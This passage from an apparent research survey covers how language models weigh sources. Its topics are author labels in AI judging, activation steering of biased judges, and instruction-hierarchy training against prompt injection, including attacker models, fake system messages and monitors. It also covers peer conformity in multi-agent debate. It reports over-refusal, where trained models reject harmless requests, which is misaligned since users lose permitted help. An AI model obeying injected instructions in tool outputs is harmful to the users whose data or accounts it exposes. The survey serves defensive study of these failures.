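$$\text{log ratio}=\log\frac{\text{attention per label token}}{\text{attention per answer token}}$$

The ratio was above zero in every model, so each label token received more attention than the average answer token. The ratio was higher for the human label than for the AI label. A short label can still receive less total attention than a long answer. For example, if each of 5 label tokens has a weight of 0.01 and each of 200 answer tokens has a weight of 0.002, the label receives five times as much attention per token but only 5% of the total, compared with 40% for the answer.

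Before the tests on models, forty people without medical training rated answers while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They also trusted answers more when these were labelled as human, by 3.80 to 3.67 on a five-point scale. They looked at the label more often when it said "human" and at the answer more often when the label said "AI", perhaps to check it. They rated GPT-4o's answers 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62, regardless of label. This difference is larger than the one between labels, although the paper's text describes the true source as having the smaller effect.

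The similarity between eye movements and attention weights is only suggestive. When Sun and colleagues replaced the label with a meaningless tag, the tag drew even more attention than the human label, so high attention is not a sign of trust. The AI label's effect on uncertainty is easier to connect to its meaning. Models spread their probability more evenly over the five scores when the label was "AI", but the meaningless tag produced about as much uncertainty as the human label. The researchers describe both measures as correlates, not causes.

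Labels may also affect people and models to different degrees, and which group they affect more seems to depend on the task. *The Human-Authorship Halo* reports a larger effect on models than on people when judging literary style, whereas *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people more than models when judging fallacies in arguments.

### Steering judges

Changing a model's activations can show whether an internal signal affects its scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of identical answers and tested six other irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most reviewers liked the answer. In three open judge models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, they computed directions from the activations that accompanied biased scores. Adding such a direction to the activations for an ordinary answer reproduced the biased scoring,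 and subtracting it in a biased case restored the original scoring. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change scores, not that judges normally arrive at biased scores through them. The directions may still be useful for warning that a cue will lower a score. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to build their detector, it distinguished such cases from others with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a detector that used only the text.

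Self-preference is harder to isolate because no label identifies the judge's own text. A model's activations do, however, contain information about authorship. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a linear boundary in the activations can separate a model's own text from other text, without using perplexity. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B could also act on such information. When shown one-sentence news summaries, the model put the probability that it had written them at 85% to 88% for its own and close to zero for those written by people.

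However, Llama seems to have recognised the style of an assistant rather than the output of its own network. It claimed summaries as its own with a probability of 89% when it had written them as a librarian, but 5% when it had written them as a pirate. It also denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which were highly predictable to it, so predictability alone can't explain its claims.

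In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by steering. Llama 3.1 8B acted as the judge, choosing between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which was better. The researchers built one steering vector from average differences between biased and unbiased choices, and another by adjusting its numbers until the model favoured the desired choice. For comparison, they trained a version of the judge on examples of good and bad choices. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice. The steering results are for prompts that did not say who wrote the summaries, while the paper gives only one set of results for the trained judge.

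| Method | Chose its own, panel disagreed | Chose its own, panel agreed | Chose GPT-3.5's, panel agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Only the reversals in the first column are corrections. The average-difference vector reversed most choices of the judge's own summary, whether or not the panel agreed with them, so it seems to have pushed the judge towards the other summary rather than the better one. If each column contained 100 cases, this vector would correct 97 choices and spoil 110. The optimised vector would correct 97 and spoil 97, and training would correct 49 and spoil 19. Training may have had an advantage, because it used examples of all three kinds.

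Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge this instability and suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or none that is linear. The instability may also arise because many of the choices they tried to correct were just poor guesses, with no favouritism for a vector to remove. Roytburg and Bozoukov, two of the researchers, later helped to show that judges often make similar mistakes when another model's inferior answer replaces their own.

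### Model size and the choice of settings

Most of these interventions used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run the same interventions on GPT-5.4 or Grok-4.20, the two models in which Kumar and Chopra found the sharpest behavioural difference between sources and users. Larger models may represent sources differently, and even Gemma-4, which is similar in size to the other open models, responds to a source in a way that a single direction doesn't control.

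Researchers also tended to report the settings that worked best. Kumar and Chopra added the authority direction to each model's activations at three layers and four strengths, then reported the combination with the largest effect. If a direction did nothing and each measurement had a random error of about 2 points, the best of the twelve results would still show an effect of about 3 points on average. Choosing the best of twelve could not produce a drop of 70 points, but it matters for small effects. Gemma-4's best result was a flip rate of 10.6%, which fell to 1.7% when the researchers repeated the run.

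They also checked their results on separate halves of the data, and 46 of 48 measurements were within 3.5 points of the reference values. But some of these checks used different layers or strengths from the main experiments, so they don't fully validate the headline figures. Xu and colleagues made a similar selection, computing their directions only from cases in which a cue had noticeably moved the score.

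Removing the authority direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%. The altered model showed no detectable loss on general knowledge and mathematics tests, though those tests were too small to rule out a loss of several points. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model still accepted correct information from a source, so it may have rejected every answer a source endorsed.

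## Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers train models to respond differently to identical text from different sources. An assistant should obey a command in a system message but treat the same command on a web page as information about the page. If this training also changes which sources a model believes, it could strengthen or weaken the deference that earlier experiments measured toward experts, users and documents.

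### The chain of command

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from developers, much like a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. This leaves models open to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will process, such as an email. Their ranking puts system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

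The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a system message tells a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper instead, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it has no other way to continue.

OpenAI has since added levels to the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, "root" rules rank above system messages. These rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. Guidelines rank lowest, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the model follows the later one.

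A higher-ranked source can also give authority to text that has none of its own. If a user asks an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, those instructions carry authority. In OpenAI's example, however, an attacker has added a step to the wiki that turns off two-factor authentication, so the assistant should ask the user before going ahead. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), models may also treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

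*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from instructions by a source that has been given authority over the task. For example, a system message can require an assistant to follow the decisions of an authenticated permission checker. A document that only claims to contain such a decision has no authority, even if it arrives through a tool as the checker's decisions do.

### The email example in formal terms

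Kariyappa and Suh rank four sources, with "history" meaning earlier turns of the conversation:

$$\text{system}\succ\text{user}\succ\text{history}\succ\text{tool}$$

They divide each message into an instruction part and a data part, and either can be empty. Let *I*(*C*) be all the instructions in a conversation *C*. The active instructions, which the model should follow, are

$$A(C)=I(C)\setminus\{\,i\in I(C):\text{some } j\in I(C)\text{ outranks } i\text{ and conflicts with it}\,\}$$

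In their example of an outsider's email asking for a confidential release date, the email's instruction part depends on the user's request:

| | User asks for a summary of new emails | User asks for replies to new emails |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | Don't share project details | Don't share project details |
| User instruction | Summarise | Reply |
| Instruction in the email | None | Give the release date |
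| Active instructions | System and user | System and user |
| Correct behaviour | Report the question | Reply without giving the date |

The model should withhold the date in both cases, but only the second requires it to resolve a conflict.

### Training on conflicts

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed these at different levels of the hierarchy. The correct answer was the one the model would give to the whole request. For most conflicting instructions, the correct answer was the one the model would give if it had never received the lower-ranked instruction. A second model wrote instructions that were hidden in search results, and it was rewarded whenever they misled the first model.

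This training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%, and resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training data by up to 34%. Describing the ranking in a system message, without the training, worked much less well. On most tests, the trained model still followed compatible instructions almost as often as before, but it became too cautious on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks.

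The training data also simplified the problem by treating every instruction on a web page as a conflict. A model that learned this perfectly would be hard to hijack through a web page, but it couldn't follow instructions on a wiki even if the user asked it to.

OpenAI's later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the right answers with a rule that works down from the highest-ranked source. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be all possible replies and *C<sub>i</sub>* the replies that satisfy the *i*th source. Then

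$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires a reply in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for ordinary prose. No reply can satisfy both, so under the rule the model should ignore the user's instruction. If a tool output also contains an instruction to include the word "kiwi", the model should follow it, because JSON can contain the word.

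Read literally, this rule would make a model obey any harmless-looking request on a web page, but the Model Spec gives tool outputs no authority of their own. Kariyappa and Suh avoid the problem by also treating an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what higher-ranked sources have authorised.

### IH-Challenge

Each IH-Challenge task has a high-ranked instruction, a space for a conflicting lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the reply. The high-ranked instruction might require a certain word or forbid the model from revealing a PIN. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that a model would fail because it ranked the instructions wrongly, not because the task was hard. They checked replies with programs instead of an LLM judge because a model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

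During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes the conflicting message. It tries a message on the model in training, gets the result of the check on the reply, and revises the message until it stops or uses up a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times and earns a reward for each reply that passes. The attacker isn't trained, but its messages get harder because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

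A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing anything that mentions a password. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the system message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, and report these results:

| Test | Before training | After training |
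|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Harmless requests from IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests from the TensorTrust benchmark | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
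| User preference score (points out of 100) | 46 | 40 |

The gains carried over to tests unlike the training tasks, but the model did not get better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages. The prompt-injection test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score on it is less reassuring than it looks. When 127 paid testers could revise their attacks, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a monitor checked the trained model's replies. An attacker model that could learn also succeeded more and more often against the trained model.

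The training also reduced over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. Averaged over the two sets of harmless requests in the table, the share handled correctly rose from 85% to 95%. All of that gain came from the IH-Challenge requests, which closely resemble the training tasks. The researchers also trained a version without the harmless-request tasks, and its average was 83.1%, slightly below the original model's:

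| Average score | With harmless-request tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness in safety-related conversations | 77.3% | 61.3% |

A developer who looked only at robustness and safety would choose the second version, which refuses far more often. General chat quality still fell despite the harmless-request tasks, though Guo and colleagues describe the drop as slight.

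### What reasoning, a reminder and training each add

A model may fail to follow the ranking because it can't apply it, or because nothing prompts it to. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, provide evidence on this by adding help in stages. They took 7,192 requests with checkable constraints and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of them to conflict with the system message. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted passages, and the rewritten request asks for no special formatting. Training rewarded replies that met the system message's constraint. A reminder in the system message also told the model to think about how the system message and the request relate, and to put the system message first.

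The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on IHEval, a benchmark of compatible and conflicting instructions.

| Version | Tool use, no conflict | Tool use, conflict | All conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 72.2% | 4.4% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning | 84.0% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| Reasoning and reminder | 83.0% | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| Reasoning, reminder and training | 84.2% | 38.7% | 63.5% |

On tool-use conflicts, reasoning added 22.2 percentage points, the reminder 6.7 and training 5.4. The training examples contained no tool messages, so the 5.4-point gain shows that what the model learned about system and user messages carried over slightly to tools. The trained model still failed on more than 60% of tool-use conflicts. Training helped much more in conversations with several turns, where accuracy on conflicts rose from 40.6% with the reminder to 84.5%.

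For a stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the reminder accounted for almost all of the improvement. The model scored 71.1% on all conflicts with reasoning, 91.0% with the reminder, and 92.5% after training. It could evidently apply the ranking already, but often didn't without the reminder.

Two control experiments with Qwen3-8B suggest that both the reward and the conflicting instructions matter in training. When the researchers assigned rewards at random, accuracy on conflicts was 41.1%, lower than with the reminder alone. When they trained only on compatible instructions, accuracy was 54.0%. General practice at following instructions may therefore explain part, but not all, of the rise from 46.5% to 63.5%.

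The full training caused little over-refusal. Qwen3-8B answered 97.6% of harmless requests in one test, down from 99.2% before training. But when Qwen3-14B was trained without reasoning, it resisted 99.85% of harmful requests and answered only 12.8% of harmless ones.

Zheng and colleagues also used 596 short test prompts from OpenAI that cover all the policies in the Model Spec. With OpenAI's usage policy in the system message, the trained Qwen3-8B complied 89.7% of the time, up from 86.6% with the policy and reminder alone. GPT-5 Thinking's published score was 89.0%. Many of these prompts concern policies other than the ranking of sources, so the similar scores don't show that the two models resolve conflicts equally well.

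### More ranks than roles

A few roles can't express every difference in authority that an agent may need. A group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom write user messages. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore attached a number to each instruction and told models to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In a coding task, for example, one instruction may require tabs for indentation while a higher-ranked one requires two spaces.

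Frontier models passed only about 40% of the tasks, and none reached 50%. But to pass, a model must satisfy every active instruction, and the non-coding tasks have about 13 each. A model that satisfied each of 13 instructions 93% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only

$$0.93^{13}\approx 0.39$$

or 39% of the tasks. The headline figure therefore doesn't mean that models resolve most conflicts wrongly.

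Other results are better evidence that the models have trouble with ranking. Accuracy fell as the researchers added levels, even when the number of instructions to satisfy stayed the same. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8% when only the format of the ranks changed. Changing the rank numbers but not their order could also affect the results, which wouldn't happen if a model simply compared ranks.

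These ranks are source labels written as ordinary text, and Zhang and colleagues assume that trusted software adds them. An application would have to prevent outsiders from adding their own labels, or anyone could claim the highest rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead trains a fixed hierarchy of five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level.

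### Where obedience breaks down

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Identification:** the model overlooks or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** it finds the instructions but ranks them wrongly or misses the conflict.
- **Realisation:** its reasoning reaches the right decision, but its reply doesn't follow it.

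The researchers placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between two conflicting instructions, then had an evaluator model examine the written reasoning behind each failure. Models generally failed more often as the distance grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at resolution when the instructions were close together, but increasingly at identification when they were far apart. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly at realisation. In one example of a realisation failure, a model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, then included the code in the reply.

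This diagnosis assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true. A simpler test also suggests that models can identify conflicts they fail to resolve. A system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a later user message asked for French. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two messages, but never when eight exchanges did. When the researchers asked the model whether the instructions conflicted, or whether a reply broke the rules, it was almost always right.

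Kariyappa and Suh use this ability in two monitors. One checks incoming messages for conflicts while the model starts to answer, and the other checks the draft reply and has the model revise it if necessary. For the three models they tested, the better monitor cut failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99%. GPT-5.3's failures fell by 86% under fixed attacks, but by only 45% when attackers could adapt. The second monitor has a model review its own work, so self-attribution bias might weaken it, though an explicit rule such as a word limit probably leaves less room for leniency than a risk rating does.

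The strength of the system role also varies between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some showed no effect of role. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but changing its activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The researchers tested this intervention on only one model and four conflicts.

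### Does learning whom to obey teach whom to believe?

No published study appears to test directly whether training a model to rank instructions by source also leads it to give more weight to factual claims from higher-ranked sources. The training experiments above measure compliance, and their control tests of knowledge and mathematics don't require a model to choose between sources.

The training data give some reason to expect that models will learn to ignore a source's commands without also learning to distrust its facts. In the sports example by Wallace and colleagues, the model should ignore a malicious command in one search result but still report the basketball score from another. A model that learned to distrust all search results would do badly on such examples. IH-Challenge gives much less guidance about belief, because its tasks mainly involve formats, required words and secrets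 rather than disputed facts.

Current models don't seem to rank sources of factual claims in the same order as they are supposed to rank sources of instructions. GPT-5.4 deferred far more to a note citing a "verified source" than to a user who claimed expertise, although a citation has no authority to give instructions. Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 accepted a wrong answer from a retrieved document more often than the same answer in a system message. But these results don't show what hierarchy training contributed, because nobody compared the models with versions trained without it.

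Believing a source may also make a model more likely to obey it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that models sometimes follow tool outputs over higher-ranked instructions. The researchers speculate, but did not test, that this may happen because tools are usually right in training examples. The output of a calculator or a Python program is generally better evidence than a user's guess, so a model might learn to trust tools and then also obey them.

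Wording that signals status can also affect which instructions a model follows. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test, Llama-3.1-70B followed a system message over a conflicting user message only 14.2% of the time. When a single user message contained two conflicting demands, the model followed the one credited to the more senior person 42.5% of the time and the one credited to the greater expert 54.8% of the time. An earlier study cited in the paper concludes that models respond more to social authority than to the intended hierarchy. A model choosing between two demands at random would follow each about half the time, so these figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. The system message also came before the user's, so position may explain part of the difference.

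Hierarchy training probably does affect whether a model believes a text's claim about its own source. Guo and colleagues found that training made their model much better at resisting attacks in which a lower-ranked message contains a fake system message, although the training had not included such attacks. The model may have learned to discount false claims of authority, or just to keep following the original instruction whatever came later. Since models can infer a speaker's role from writing style as well as from tags, an ability to discount false authority could matter even when a message makes no explicit claim about its source.

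Training can change whose facts a model prefers. Pan and colleagues found that training on people's preferences between replies made small models favour facts from the user's turn, but the training examples weren't designed to teach models to rank instructions by source.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing materials, comparing Qwen3-8B before and after training on conflicting instructions and using the version trained only on compatible instructions as a control. Each version would receive the same factual claim, with no command attached, in a system message, a user message or a tool output. The prompt would give the claim's source the same record of accuracy each time, so Bayes' rule would require the same change in belief wherever the claim appeared. If training on conflicting instructions widened the gap in belief between system messages and tool outputs more than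 the control training did, learning whom to obey would have changed whom the model believes. Replacing the claim with an essay to grade would test whether the training also affects ratings.

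## Experiments in which several models exchange answers

In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question separately. Each of these agents then reads some of the others' answers and revises its own. After one or more rounds, the software takes the majority answer. Developers hope that the agents will correct one another's mistakes. Debate also puts an agent's own answer and a peer's answer in the same prompt, so it can show which one the agent gives more weight.

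### Conformity and obstinacy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the simplest case, in which all agents are copies of one model and each reads the answer of a single peer. They looked only at disagreements and measured how often an agent switched to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). These two shares can add up to less than 1 because an agent may choose a third answer.

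A gap between them is not necessarily a bias, since an agent that already half believed its peer's answer has good reason to switch. To separate belief from bias, the researchers describe an agent's belief as a number of points on each option. The probability that the agent gives an option is that option's share of all the points. Reading an answer adds points to it, and the number added may depend on whether the prompt credits the answer to a peer or to the agent itself. If *α* stands for the points before the update, *w* for the points added and *T* for the total afterwards, then

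$$\text{conformity}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}}+w_{\text{peer}}}{T},\qquad \text{obstinacy}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{self}}+w_{\text{self}}}{T}$$

and the gap between them is

$$\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{self}})+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{self}})}{T}$$

The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is the difference in the weight given to each source.

Suppose an agent starts with 2 points on its own answer and 2 on its peer's, then adds 1 point for having given its own answer and 2 for seeing its peer's. Conformity is (2 + 2)/7 = 4/7, and obstinacy is (2 + 1)/7 = 3/7. If both answers added the same number of points, the gap would be zero. But if the agent had started with 3 points on its own answer and 1 on its peer's, adding the same 1 and 2 points would give a conformity of 3/7 and an obstinacy of 4/7, so the agent would look stubborn even though it gave its peer's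 answer twice as much weight as its own.

Copies of one model are equally likely to be on either side of a disagreement, so differences in belief should cancel out over many questions. Any remaining average gap should come from how much weight the copies give an answer based on who supposedly wrote it.

### Removing the labels

Choi and colleagues tested five open models on hard science questions (GPQA), professional medicine questions (MMLU), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The standard prompt called one answer "your most recent opinion" and listed the other under "other agents' opinions". The anonymous prompt listed both as numbered opinions from agents, in random order. The table shows conformity minus obstinacy after one round, so a positive number means agents followed their peers more often than they kept their own answers.

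| Model | Medicine, labelled | Medicine, anonymous | Mathematics, labelled | Mathematics, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.036 | −0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.124 | −0.096 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.302 | −0.157 |

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer after 80.0% of disagreements on medicine and kept its own after 19.2%. Without labels, it switched after 51.2% and kept its own after 48.8%. Labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and towards their own in the other two, both with Mistral-7B. For every model except Mistral-7B, labels had less effect in mathematics than in medicine, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a diagnosis.

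The experiment doesn't show why following a peer is more common than sticking to one's own answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this to training on human preferences, which can penalise replies that contradict someone. The prompt may also contribute, since it ends with an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response. In the labelled version, those words follow the peer's answer and seem to refer only to it, while in the anonymous version they cover both answers. The fall from 0.608 to 0.024 is therefore the combined effect of removing the labels, shuffling the order and changing what the instruction refers to.

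The theory also predicts that every anonymous gap should be close to zero, but Llama's on medicine was −0.157, as large as its labelled gap and in the opposite direction. Choi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so this may be due to chance. Large effects like Qwen's are much safer to interpret than small ones.

The bias grew in a second round of debate and shrank when agents had different personas, such as doctor or programmer. With different personas, it fell from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-32B on medicine. According to the paper's main text, the bias can compound with more peers, but in the experiment in its appendix, the bias fell when Qwen2.5-7B faced four peers that disagreed with it.

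### Why accuracy hardly changed

Removing the labels left final accuracy largely unchanged, which is not very surprising in a debate between copies. Suppose five agents split three to two, and each is the peer of one other agent. If all five copied their peers, each answer would move to a different agent, and the vote would still be three to two. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if all agents are equally likely to give the right answer, shifting weight between an agent's own answer and its peer's doesn't change the expected probability of being right.

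The proof treats each answer as a vote of fixed weight, whatever argument comes with it. Real agents seem to do a little better. On medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer for its peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to accept a peer's correction. This should improve accuracy, but only on questions where agents disagree. If they disagree on a tenth of the questions, a gain of 10 percentage points on those adds one point to overall accuracy.

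*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude 4 Sonnet on 50 data-cleaning tasks, where one agent proposed a series of steps and another criticised them. With role labels, 91.5% of table cells were correct, compared with 89.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, critics that saw the role labels softened their objections, while those that did not rejected faulty steps outright.

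### A label with the opposite effect

In a later experiment, described in *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that an agent gives text more weight when the prompt presents it as the agent's own. They ran debates between three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) and swapped an agent's previous answer with a peer's, so that each appeared under the other's label with its wording unchanged. They tested the swap with the agent's own slot before the peers' answers and after them, so a preference for one position can't explain the result.

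Moving a text from the peer's slot to the agent's own slot multiplied the odds of choosing that text's answer over the other answer by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Wang and Koch similarly found that a planted moral position influenced models most when the prompt described it as their own.

Batra and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Choi and colleagues, who found that the same Llama model favoured its peers. Unlike Choi and colleagues, Batra and colleagues read the model's preference before it had written any reasoning, used two peers instead of one, and swapped the labels instead of removing them. Perhaps the label "your own" does add weight to a text, but something else in Choi and colleagues' prompt, such as its closing instruction, pulls agents more strongly towards the peer. Swapping the labels in Choi and colleagues' single-peer debates, and letting the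 agents reason before answering, would test this.

The label is only part of a peer's influence. A peer's reasoning without its final answer moved Qwen's preference about twice as far as the answer without the reasoning. Much of this influence came before the agent wrote anything. When Batra and colleagues made Qwen answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, 65.4% of the changes it would go on to make had already happened, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without seeing any peers. The reasons an agent writes after reading its peers may therefore often justify a switch it has already made.

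### When agreement stops being evidence

Three matching answers are strong evidence if the agents reached them separately, but weak evidence if two agents copied the third. Batra and colleagues measured this by the correlation *ρ* between the agents' successes and failures on the same question:

$$\text{effective number of voters}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Three agents count as three if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (*ρ* = 1).

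On questions where three agents at first disagreed, they counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate. Agents that reconsidered for twelve rounds without reading one another counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Compared with a vote on the first answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 for Llama. But all three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often than they did without communication, with the rate rising from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama.

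A model that reads the result of such a debate could easily be overconfident. Schuster and colleagues found that models gave extra weight to a second copy of the same table, and three agreeing transcripts may have a similar effect. A developer can avoid some of this overconfidence by also passing on the answers the agents gave before they read anything from one another.

### Majorities from the same group or another

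In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether a peer's group affects its influence. They showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers and counted how often a model gave up its own judgment to follow them. Without group labels, models did so 13.3% of the time. The table shows the rates with labels.

| Grouping | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
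|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colour groups give the clearest evidence of an error. Membership of Group Green is unrelated to whether a peer knows chemistry, so it should not affect how far a model trusts the peer's answer. The labels for model families are harder to interpret. The other family was always GPT, so models may have reacted to that name rather than to outsiders in general. The rise for a model's own family was also not statistically significant.

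A single peer who gave the right answer did not reliably help the model resist a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct peer from the other group raised the rate of following the majority from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three groupings. A correct peer from the model's own group left the rate almost unchanged. Seeing both labels together may make the groups more noticeable, as paired human and AI labels do in a forced choice.

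Asking models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. The rate without group labels fell to 6.7%, and the rates for the colour groups fell to 8.0% and 4.8%. However, Soffer and colleagues cite *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) as evidence that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept the majority's answer when it is right.

The preference for AI peers over human ones doesn't extend to human experts. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) credited earlier answers to friends, human experts or other language models, and found that four models followed the experts most, even when the experts were wrong. Unlike "human participant", the label "human expert" suggests competence.

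### Larger models and mixed teams

Evidence from larger commercial models is more limited. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) had three agents score political statements from −2 to 2 on three scales, read one another's scores and reasons, and revise their own scores. In three versions, all the agents were copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2). A fourth version used one of each. Dietrich measured how many points agents moved towards their peers' average, with model names either visible or hidden throughout.

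| Team | Names visible | Names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| Gemini | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| GPT | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| Mixed | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

Dietrich concludes that names make agents of the same model more inclined to follow one another, and that mixed teams resist this. The data don't support such a firm conclusion, because none of the differences is statistically significant. Dietrich also ran the version with visible names twice. The Gemini team's figure was 0.407 in the other run, a change of 0.06 with identical prompts, which is larger than the supposed effect of hiding the names.

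Persuasion does not explain all of the larger movement towards peers either, which occurred with or without names. A score that is unusually high by chance will tend to fall when a model scores the statement again, even if the model has read nothing new. Batra and colleagues' agents that reconsidered alone provide a control for this, but Dietrich's experiment has none.

Names had clearer effects when one model managed others. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested eight managing models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Swapping the family labels of their assistants changed whose answers the managing models got. Hiding the labels helped more consistently than the other two safeguards tested.

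### Text that changes its apparent source

In a debate, as in any pipeline where one model's output becomes another's input, the software decides how to label each answer. Suppose one model researches a question and a second writes the report. The same research will appear to come from a different source depending on whether the software passes it to the second model as a user message, as a tool result or, if it merges the two conversations, as part of the second model's own history.

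Each way of presenting research to a model carries a different risk. Research in a user message gains the user's authority, and a tool result can make an unchecked guess look like something a program found. Presenting research as the model's own earlier output encourages the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured.

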